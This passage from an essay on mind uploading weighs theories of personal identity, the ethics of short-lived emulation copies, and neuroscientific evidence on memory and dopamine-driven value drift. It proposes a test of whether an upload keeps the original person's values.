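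According to closest-continuer theories, Dave is whoever continues him best, provided the continuation is good enough. This matches common sense in most cases, but it makes survival depend on events elsewhere. Suppose a hospital in Boston scans Dave and believes the scan has killed him, and a laboratory in Paris starts the copy. The copy is Dave if his brain is dead, but if his brain later turns out to be alive, the copy never was Dave, even though nothing about the copy has changed.

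### Animals and unbroken paths

The philosopher Eric Olson thinks we are human animals. The animal sitting in your chair can think, so if you were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, which seems implausible. Uploading can't move an animal into a computer, so no upload could be you, however well it remembered your life. On this view, copying causes no puzzle, because BioDave is the only animal involved.

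Brain transplants are a problem for Olson's view. If surgeons moved your cerebrum (the large upper part of the brain) into another body, most people would say you had gone with it and woken up there. Olson has to say that you stayed behind, as a living body that can't think. His view is also incomplete for ems. It implies that an em is not the human it came from, but it includes no rule for when one em is the same individual as another.

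Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object to uploading on more general grounds. They argue that a person, like any other concrete thing, has to follow a continuous path through space and time. A destructive scan destroys the brain in one place, and a program starts in another, with only data passing between them. The same data could also start a dozen programs, and Dave can't have followed a path to all of them. They have similar doubts about gradual replacement.

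Novels and computer programs survive as data and can start again anywhere, but the comparison may not extend to people, because a novel exists wherever there is a copy of it and most people think of themselves as one particular individual. But requiring an unbroken path for survival would make em society very dangerous. Hanson expected uploads to travel over ordinary communication lines, and each trip would then kill the traveller and create a replacement.

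Backups raise the same issue. Hanson thought they would make anyone who could afford them nearly immortal. But yesterday's backup is a copy that technicians made while the original was alive and then left switched off. Anyone who thinks BioDave is Dave, and that DigiDave therefore isn't, should hesitate to say that a backup becomes Dave when BioDave dies. Parfit would be less worried, since he would count the loss as one day's experience.

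### Chalmers's assessment

Chalmers thinks that gradual uploading is the safest kind. Suppose that chips replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any single month's replacement would kill him. If none does, the being at the end is Dave. The process could instead take hours or even seconds, with Dave conscious throughout. Chalmers's best argument that Dave would also survive an instant destructive upload is that it differs only slightly from the fastest gradual one.

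A critic can reply that Dave survives gradual replacement because of the intermediate stages, which an instant upload lacks. People often make the same point about the ship of Theseus, which seems to remain the same ship as its crew replace its planks one by one, whereas an exact copy built from scratch seems to be a new ship. But if someone kept all the old planks and put them back together, the rebuilt ship would also have a claim to be the original. Surgeons could likewise keep the neurons they removed and reassemble them into a working brain. There would then be two candidates for Dave again, so gradual replacement does not completely avoid the problem of copies.

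Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He leans towards thinking the same of destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it. Destructive scanning will almost certainly arrive long before gradual replacement, so the first people to upload would probably have to use the method he is less sure about.

Other philosophers are divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive teletransportation, which destroys the body and builds an exact copy from new matter. Another 31 per cent said the person would die. Among those who held a psychological view of identity, 67 per cent said the person would survive, compared with 12 per cent of those who held a biological view. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a little over half of respondents said that uploading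 would kill the person, and roughly a quarter said the person would survive.

### A copy that works for an hour

Hanson did not try to choose among these theories. He expected uploads who copied themselves at different times to produce a "zoo" of more or less similar beings, and he thought dealing with them would require "richer concepts of identity". Custom and law would have to settle which copies should get Christmas cards and which should be punished for a crime. He suggested that one workable rule is to hold every copy responsible for what any of them does, with fines where possible and insurance to spread the cost. Under that rule, an em could not escape punishment by creating a spur to commit a fraud and then deleting it.

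People can settle property and liability by agreement, but it is less clear that they can settle whether a spur, a short-lived copy, loses anything when it ends. Suppose an uploaded lawyer copies herself at nine o'clock. The spur drafts a contract, sends it to the client at ten and ends. The original spends that hour in a meeting and carries on afterward.

Hanson compared such an ending to forgetting a drunken party, and Parfit made a similar comparison to sleeping pills that erase memories of the last half hour before sleep. People who take these pills don't think they are about to die, although nobody will remember what they are thinking. But the person who wakes up has the same brain as the night before, and it may keep a mood or a half-formed habit. The original lawyer, by contrast, gets only the contract from the spur's hour.

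If Parfit is right about what matters, the spur's end is a small loss, because the original shares everything except the last hour. The loss would be greater the longer a copy had run. A copy who had worked for ten years, married and changed her mind about most things would lose nearly as much, if she were ended, as anyone who dies. Cerullo's theory also allows the lawyer to survive, although one of her streams of consciousness stops.

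On a theory that requires an unbroken path, the spur is a separate person who lives for an hour and then dies. An em who used ten spurs a day would cause 3,650 deaths in a subjective year. The spur would remember agreeing to the arrangement at 9:00, but on this view someone else gave that consent, so it would not make the death acceptable. If the spur asked at 9:55 to keep running, an employer who refused would be killing someone who wanted to live.

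We can't judge which theory is right by how willingly ems accept such endings, because the selection Hanson describes would favour ems who don't mind them, whether or not those ems were correct. Almost everyone in an em economy could therefore be calm about being deleted but mistaken about what it meant for them.

If ems are conscious, employers could wrong a spur by making its hour miserable, even if ending it did no harm. The pain would be just as bad for the spur whether or not anyone remembered it. Shanahan's torture case illustrates this, because few people would agree to an hour of agony on the promise that they would forget it.

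Ems who were unsure could save their spurs instead of deleting them. A complete copy takes about 1.7 petabytes, but a spur's record would need to include only the synapses that had changed. If an hour's work altered one synapse in a thousand, that would be about 1.7 terabytes. Saving ten spurs a day would take about 6 petabytes a year, more than three times the memory needed to run the lawyer. Where wages are close to the cost of hardware, few ems could afford to save every spur.

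## How exact must a copy be to keep memory, character and values?

Real uploads would contain errors, although philosophical arguments about uploading usually assume a perfect copy. Whether an error matters depends on what people want from the upload. An employer needs an upload that does the original's job as well as she did (the job standard). Her family want one whose character they recognise and whose memories match hers (the recognition standard). Anyone who would trust it with her money, or with power over other people, also needs it to share her values (the values standard).

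An upload could meet the job standard and still lack the original person's memories of their family. The British musician Clive Wearing lost nearly all his memories of past events to a brain infection in 1985, but he could still play the piano and conduct a choir. Skills and memories of events depend on partly different brain systems, so a model could reproduce one accurately but not the other.

Good values don't guarantee good work either. A lawyer with early dementia may be as kind and honest as ever but unable to practise. Values still depend partly on memory, because much of what people want concerns particular people and projects. A woman's upload can't want what she wanted for her daughter if it doesn't remember the daughter. The hardest case is an upload that works well, remembers everything and convinces its friends that it's the same person, but wants different things from the original.

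### Where does the brain keep memories?

Most research suggests that synapses store memories, although Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) say in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that conclusive evidence is still missing. Poo and colleagues (2016) call the mechanism of memory one of biology's great unsolved problems in *What is memory?*, but they also claim a clear consensus that memories reside in specific groups of synapses. Both statements can be true, since biologists may know roughly where a memory is without knowing which features of the synapses hold it.

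Since 2012, researchers have been able to tag neurons in a mouse's hippocampus (a region important for memory) and later make the mouse recall a particular experience by switching those neurons on with light. They have also erased memories, created artificial ones and linked two memories together. These experiments show that particular groups of neurons matter for memory, but not which part of a cell stores the information, because the light activates whole cells.

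The candidates for how the brain stores memory include the number of receptors at a synapse, new synapses, ion channels that make a cell more excitable, chemical changes to the cell's DNA, the insulation around axons, and the mesh of molecules between cells. A wiring diagram would show new synapses but hardly any of the ion channels. Several mechanisms might store the same memory, in which case an emulation could leave some of them out.

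### Memory after the brain goes quiet

Surgeons who repair the aorta, the main artery from the heart, sometimes have to stop the patient's circulation. They protect the brain by cooling the patient first, often to about 18 °C. McDevitt, Gul and colleagues (2022), in *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest*, describe how the brain's electrical activity breaks up into bursts as the patient cools, with longer and longer gaps between them, until an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording from electrodes on the scalp) is flat. According to WFSA's *Cardiothoracic Anaesthesia*, the EEG is flat in 60 per cent of patients at 18 °C and 99 per cent at 12.5 °C.

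If memories existed only as continuing electrical activity, these patients would wake up without any. For *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues sent questionnaires to 45 people with mentally demanding jobs who had undergone this procedure, and 29 replied. Their circulation had stopped for an average of 27 minutes. Each patient and an informant, usually a spouse, rated changes since the operation from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much improved), with 3 meaning "not much change". Patients' ratings averaged 3.01 and informants' ratings averaged 3.00. Ratings of memory were also close to 3.

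A flat EEG doesn't prove that every neuron is silent. In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) reported slow waves in three of the nine patients with usable recordings while circulation was stopped. The recordings came from a strip of electrodes on the forehead, and most of the study's EEG data were unusable, so the waves may be weak evidence of neural activity. Even if they were real, such weak activity seems unlikely to hold a lifetime of memories.

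Animal experiments also suggest that old memories depend on stable structures. Blocking the production of new proteins during or soon after training disrupts a new memory, but blocking it six or more days later doesn't affect recall. This supports the case for uploading, because a scan of preserved tissue records mostly structure.

When mature hippocampal neurons get cold, many of their dendritic spines (the small bumps where most excitatory synapses form) disappear, then return in the same places as the cells warm up. Something other than the spines must therefore record where they belong. If technicians cool a brain before fixing it, a scan might miss those synapses. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation should avoid this problem, because technicians fix the tissue before they cool it.

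The surgical evidence also shows that friends may miss mental decline. CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* summarises a study that tested patients before and after aortic surgery. Surgeons stopped the circulation of 29 patients, and 11 of them developed a mental deficit, compared with 13 of the 33 whose circulation wasn't stopped. Some of the deficits were in memory. The similar rates suggest that stopping the circulation wasn't the main cause. But more than a third of each group got worse on formal tests, while the spouses in the questionnaire study saw almost no change on average. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have assessed patients at different stages of recovery, but it suggests that a family's approval is a weak test of an upload's memory.

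### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain contains

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists whether a preserved brain would still contain its memories. They invited two groups between August and October 2024. Among researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, 33 responded, or 12 per cent of those reached. Among people listed in the booklets of a computational neuroscience conference, 279 responded, or 7 per cent.

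About 70 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. But only 46 per cent agreed that one could, in principle, read even a single non-trivial memory from a complete snapshot of the brain's structure, including its molecules, and 32 per cent disagreed.

These answers seem inconsistent, since a snapshot that includes every molecule must include the synapses. One explanation is that finding a memory is different from reading it. When the survey asked what else a reader would need, the most popular answer was recordings of changing brain activity. An emulation wouldn't have to decode its memories, because it would use them as the original brain did, but it would need accurate cell models.

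The survey also asked for probabilities, on the assumption that technicians had preserved the brain successfully with aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation.

| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Could someone in theory decode at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain? | 41% |
| Could someone in theory build an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour, using activity recordings only from other members of the species? | 40% |
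| Could they do so with detailed recordings from the same individual as well? | 62% |

Few respondents gave answers near the median of 41 per cent. The answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so the field looks divided rather than mildly doubtful. The memory specialists had a lower median than the conference group (30 per cent compared with 50 per cent), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

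The first two medians are also oddly close. Reproducing an animal's memory in general takes far more information than decoding a few memories, so one would expect its median to be lower. Some respondents may think the information is either all there or all lost. Others may have been guessing, and a few called their own answers "wild speculation" in their comments. Because response rates were so low, the survey is better evidence of disagreement than of the true probability.

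The rise to 62 per cent is more useful because it suggests that people who want to be uploaded should have their brains recorded while they are alive. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked when emulations would exist, and the median answers were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The human date is much later than Schons's estimate and the median in Sandberg's model.

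### How a drug can change what someone wants

Neuromodulators and hormones affect what people want as well as how they feel. Many dopamine neurons fire more when something turns out better than expected and less when it turns out worse, and these signals help an animal learn what to seek. Hormones reach the brain through the blood. One from the stomach increases hunger, testosterone affects sexual desire, and a shortage of thyroid hormone can cause depression.

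A perfect scan of the brain would show the receptors for these hormones but not the glands that produce most of them. Modellers would therefore need a simulated body that released the right amounts at the right times. They could learn some of those amounts from blood samples taken in the weeks before the scan. But they would also have to decide, for example, whether an upload that needs no food should still get hungry.

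Parkinson's disease provides the best evidence of what happens when dopamine signalling changes. The disease kills neurons that produce dopamine, so doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly. In 2010, the psychiatrist Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a study of four impulse-control disorders in 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada: compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. Among patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17 per cent had at least one of these disorders, compared with 7 per cent of those who were not. Overall, 14 per cent of patients had at least one. A third of those affected had more than one, according to a German clinical guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*. In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, Binck,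 Pauly and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in Luxembourg, 15.4 per cent against 6.9.

These were surveys, so they can't show by themselves that the drugs caused the behaviour. The disease might cause it, and sicker patients might take more drugs. Molde, Moussavi and colleagues (2018), in *Impulse-Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, combined 14 studies comparing patients with healthy people. Untreated patients had almost the same odds of an impulse-control disorder as healthy people (an odds ratio of 1.03), while treated patients had about 2.5 times the odds.

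A French study that followed 411 patients for up to five years strengthens the case. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought* reports that disorders became more common with higher doses and longer use, and gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drugs. Among patients who had no disorder at the start, 90 of the 260 who took a dopamine agonist at some point developed one, compared with four of the 46 who never took the drug, according to the counts in MDedge and NEJM Journal Watch. Patients and doctors chose the treatments, so this was not a randomised trial, but the link with dose and the recovery after stopping are hard to explain unless the drugs caused the disorders.

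### A fault that appears later

One explanation for the gambling is that the drugs keep dopamine receptors active even when a patient loses, which weakens the signal that should teach her to stop. A simple learning rule shows how much this could matter. Let $V$ be the value she expects from a bet and $r$ the amount she actually wins or loses. After each bet, she adjusts $V$ towards $r$, at a rate $\alpha_+$ if the result was better than she expected and $\alpha_-$ if it was worse:

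$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha_{\pm}\,(r - V)$$

Suppose a bet pays £100 one time in ten and loses £15 the other nine times. Her estimate settles, on average, where the pull of the wins balances the pull of the losses:

$$0.1\,\alpha_+\,(100 - V) = 0.9\,\alpha_-\,(V + 15)$$

If the two rates are equal, $V$ settles at −£3.50, the true average, and she avoids the bet. If she learns from losses at only half the normal rate, $V$ settles at about +£5.90 and the bet looks attractive, even though she still knows the rules and remembers every loss.

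Suppose the modellers copied her synapses perfectly but set $\alpha_-$ too low in her upload. The upload would begin with her estimate of −£3.50, so it would turn down the bet on its first day and pass any test of its attitude to gambling. If each win moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards £100, the estimate would on average rise above zero after about nine bets.

Hanson's "mild drugs" standard is therefore a poor guide to values, even if it works well for jobs. If an upload went mad because its makers had got its hormones wrong, as Hanson expected of near-miss models, people would notice. The Parkinson's evidence suggests that an upload could also fail less obviously, by remembering its life and doing its job but gradually coming to want other things.

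The evidence does not show that every chemical error would corrupt an upload's values. More than four in five of the patients taking dopamine agonists in Weintraub's study had none of the four disorders. Those who did wanted ordinary things, such as food, sex and money, too much. Their considered values may have survived, since someone can gamble compulsively and wish she didn't. But Molde and colleagues say that patients often show these behaviours without feeling distressed, and that families and doctors may not recognise them as side effects. If an upload showed no distress, its family might attribute the change to the strangeness of its new life.

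Correcting an error in an upload's dopamine system might only require changing a number, much as a doctor lowers a dose. But somebody would have to notice the problem first, and an upload that enjoyed gambling might not agree to the change. To reduce this difficulty, people could write down before the scan which changes they would want their uploads to accept.

### A test for an individual upload

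People don't answer every question the same way twice, so a fair test would compare three rates of disagreement. Let $D_{\text{self}}$ be how often the woman disagrees with her own answers from another day, $D_{\text{upload}}$ how often the upload disagrees with her, and $D_{\text{others}}$ how often other people do. Then define

$$q = \frac{D_{\text{upload}} - D_{\text{self}}}{D_{\text{others}} - D_{\text{self}}}$$

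A score of 0 means the upload differs from her no more than she differs from herself, and a score of 1 means it differs from her as much as other people do. Testers must measure $D_{\text{self}}$ before a destructive scan. They should do so over several months, preferably before she becomes seriously ill, since pain and medication could change her answers.

Here are some invented results for the uploaded lawyer.

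| What the questions cover | $D_{\text{self}}$ | $D_{\text{upload}}$ | $D_{\text{others}}$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in drafting contracts | 4% | 5% | 12% | 0.13 |
| Events in her life | 3% | 8% | 60% | 0.09 |
| Choices about money, risk and other people | 6% | 13% | 20% | 0.50 |

This upload would probably keep its job and convince its family, but its values are halfway between the lawyer's and a typical other person's. Testers should report the three scores separately, because their average is only 0.24, which would hide this problem.

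Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for an individual emulation requires its activity to be more like the original brain's than any other brain's is. Applied to values, that standard could be too easy or surprisingly hard to meet, depending on who else is compared with the original. The upload's values are closer to the lawyer's than the average person's are, but if her sister disagrees with her on only 12 per cent of the questions about values, the sister is a better match than the upload.

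The number of questions matters too. With 400 questions about values, the gap between 6 and 13 per cent is more than three times its standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain it. With 50 questions, the same gap would be only 1.2 standard errors, and the testers could conclude very little.

The testers should also check whether the disagreements lean in one direction. An upload that disagreed on 13 per cent of 400 questions would give 52 different answers. If all 52 involved risk and the changes were random, about 26 should favour more risk, give or take four. If 40 did, the testers should suspect a faulty rule, perhaps in the dopamine system, and look for it before the upload's choices drifted further.

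Testers should include questions about events the woman has rarely described, because a story she has told a hundred times may survive damage that would destroy a memory she has seldom shared. They should score the upload against her own earlier answers rather than the facts. If she believes that her parents' first car was blue when it was red, an accurate upload should believe it too. A shared mistake is especially good evidence, because a program that had learned about her life from photographs and letters would give the correct color.

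An upload would also remember taking the tests, so it might repeat her answer about giving to charity even if it no longer felt the same way. Testers could avoid this by asking new questions that involve the same trade-offs. They should also keep her answers secret from the modellers, who might otherwise adjust the upload until it passed.

Waking up in a computer could change even an entirely accurate copy. To allow for this, testers could have the woman answer some of the questions before the scan while using a virtual body like her upload's. They couldn't reproduce some parts of the experience, such as learning that her old body is dead or that she can be copied.

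No set of questions can cover every situation, and uploads might face some that no human ever has. Researchers could look for hidden differences, like those between models of the crab's digestive rhythm, by building several versions of the upload with different settings that fit the scan and recordings equally well. They could then put all the versions in the same unusual situations. If the versions made very different choices, the scan and recordings had not determined her values. But each version might be conscious, so this test would raise serious ethical problems.

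### Values after the first day

Testers should repeat the test as the upload ages, because faults in its learning rules would appear slowly. They would have to schedule the tests by the upload's own time. At 1,000 times human speed, an upload lives through 19 years in a calendar week, so a test every calendar year would come once every 1,000 years of its life.

Even a perfect upload's values would change over time. Suppose a person's answers about values shift by 1 percentage point a year in a random direction. After $n$ years the typical shift would be about $\sqrt{n}$ points, so it would take about 400 years to reach 20 points, the gap between the lawyer and other people in the example. If every shift went in the same direction, it would take only 20 years. These figures are invented, and real people's values may settle down with age. But the example shows why an accurate scan protects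 someone's values only at the start, and why a small, steady bias can be more dangerous than larger random changes.

Nobody knows what a mind would be like after several centuries. Hanson wrote in 1994 that very old uploads might "go crazy in some now unknown way", and suggested that owners might train only backups saved before some critical age. Restoring a backup would also bring back the upload's earlier values, along with any faults in its learning rules. At 1,000 times human speed, an upload would live through 500 years in six months, so people would soon find out whether very old minds stayed sane.

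People could also edit an upload's values deliberately. Hanson considered crude methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or torture, which an experimenter could try repeatedly from the same saved state. He didn't recommend them, and he suspected that ordinary human values were varied and flexible enough to make them unnecessary. As evidence, he said that identical twins who live together differ more than those raised apart, so an upload with a million copies might try even harder to be different. The evidence for the twin claim is weak, since the Minnesota study of twins raised apart found them about as alike in personality as twins raised together.

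The controls that let a developer repair a fault in an upload's dopamine system would also give employers the power over workers' rewards that Alexander fears, whether or not they needed such methods. If someone other than the employer kept a copy of the original test results, such tampering would at least be easier to detect.

### Copying only the useful parts

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom worried that engineers might learn enough about the brain from emulation research to build "neuromorphic" AI before anyone could copy a whole person. Such AI would use some of the brain's methods without being a copy of anyone. It could be highly capable but lack human values. He saw this as a reason to hesitate before speeding up emulation research.

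A partial emulation could create the same danger. The cortex and cerebellum contain almost all the brain's neurons and do much of the work in skilled jobs. Hunger, sexual desire and attachment depend heavily on much smaller structures such as the hypothalamus, which is well under 1 per cent of the brain. The hypothalamus also relies on many neuropeptides, including oxytocin, whose signals took researchers decades to explain. A company in a hurry might therefore copy the cortex and replace the hypothalamus with a simple reward for finishing tasks.

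One reply is that the result wouldn't work. Hanson expects that removing any major human capacity would damage something employers want. Mice that can't make dopamine provide some support, because they starve with food in front of them unless treated. A cortex without any source of motivation might be just as passive. But a company might supply an artificial source. Researchers used rewards to make the digital sphinx walk like a fly, although a worm has no drive to do so. An artificial reward might similarly get useful work out of a human cortex while leaving out most of what its owner cared about.

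Leaving out the hypothalamus would save little scanning, because a whole-brain scan would already include it, but it would save modelling work. If the cortex worked well enough with a substitute, the company might never pay for years of research on small groups of hormone-releasing cells.

Partial emulations would add less to the danger than if they had come first, because capable AI systems that copy nobody's brain are already in wide use. But they could still be unusually easy to trust by mistake. A system built from a woman's cortex might speak in her voice and remember her daughter's name, so people might give it responsibilities they would never give to an unfamiliar program. Developers could lower this risk by modelling the hypothalamus and the neuromodulators before assembling a working human cortex, and by requiring the upload to score well on the values test as well as the job test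 before anyone put it to work.
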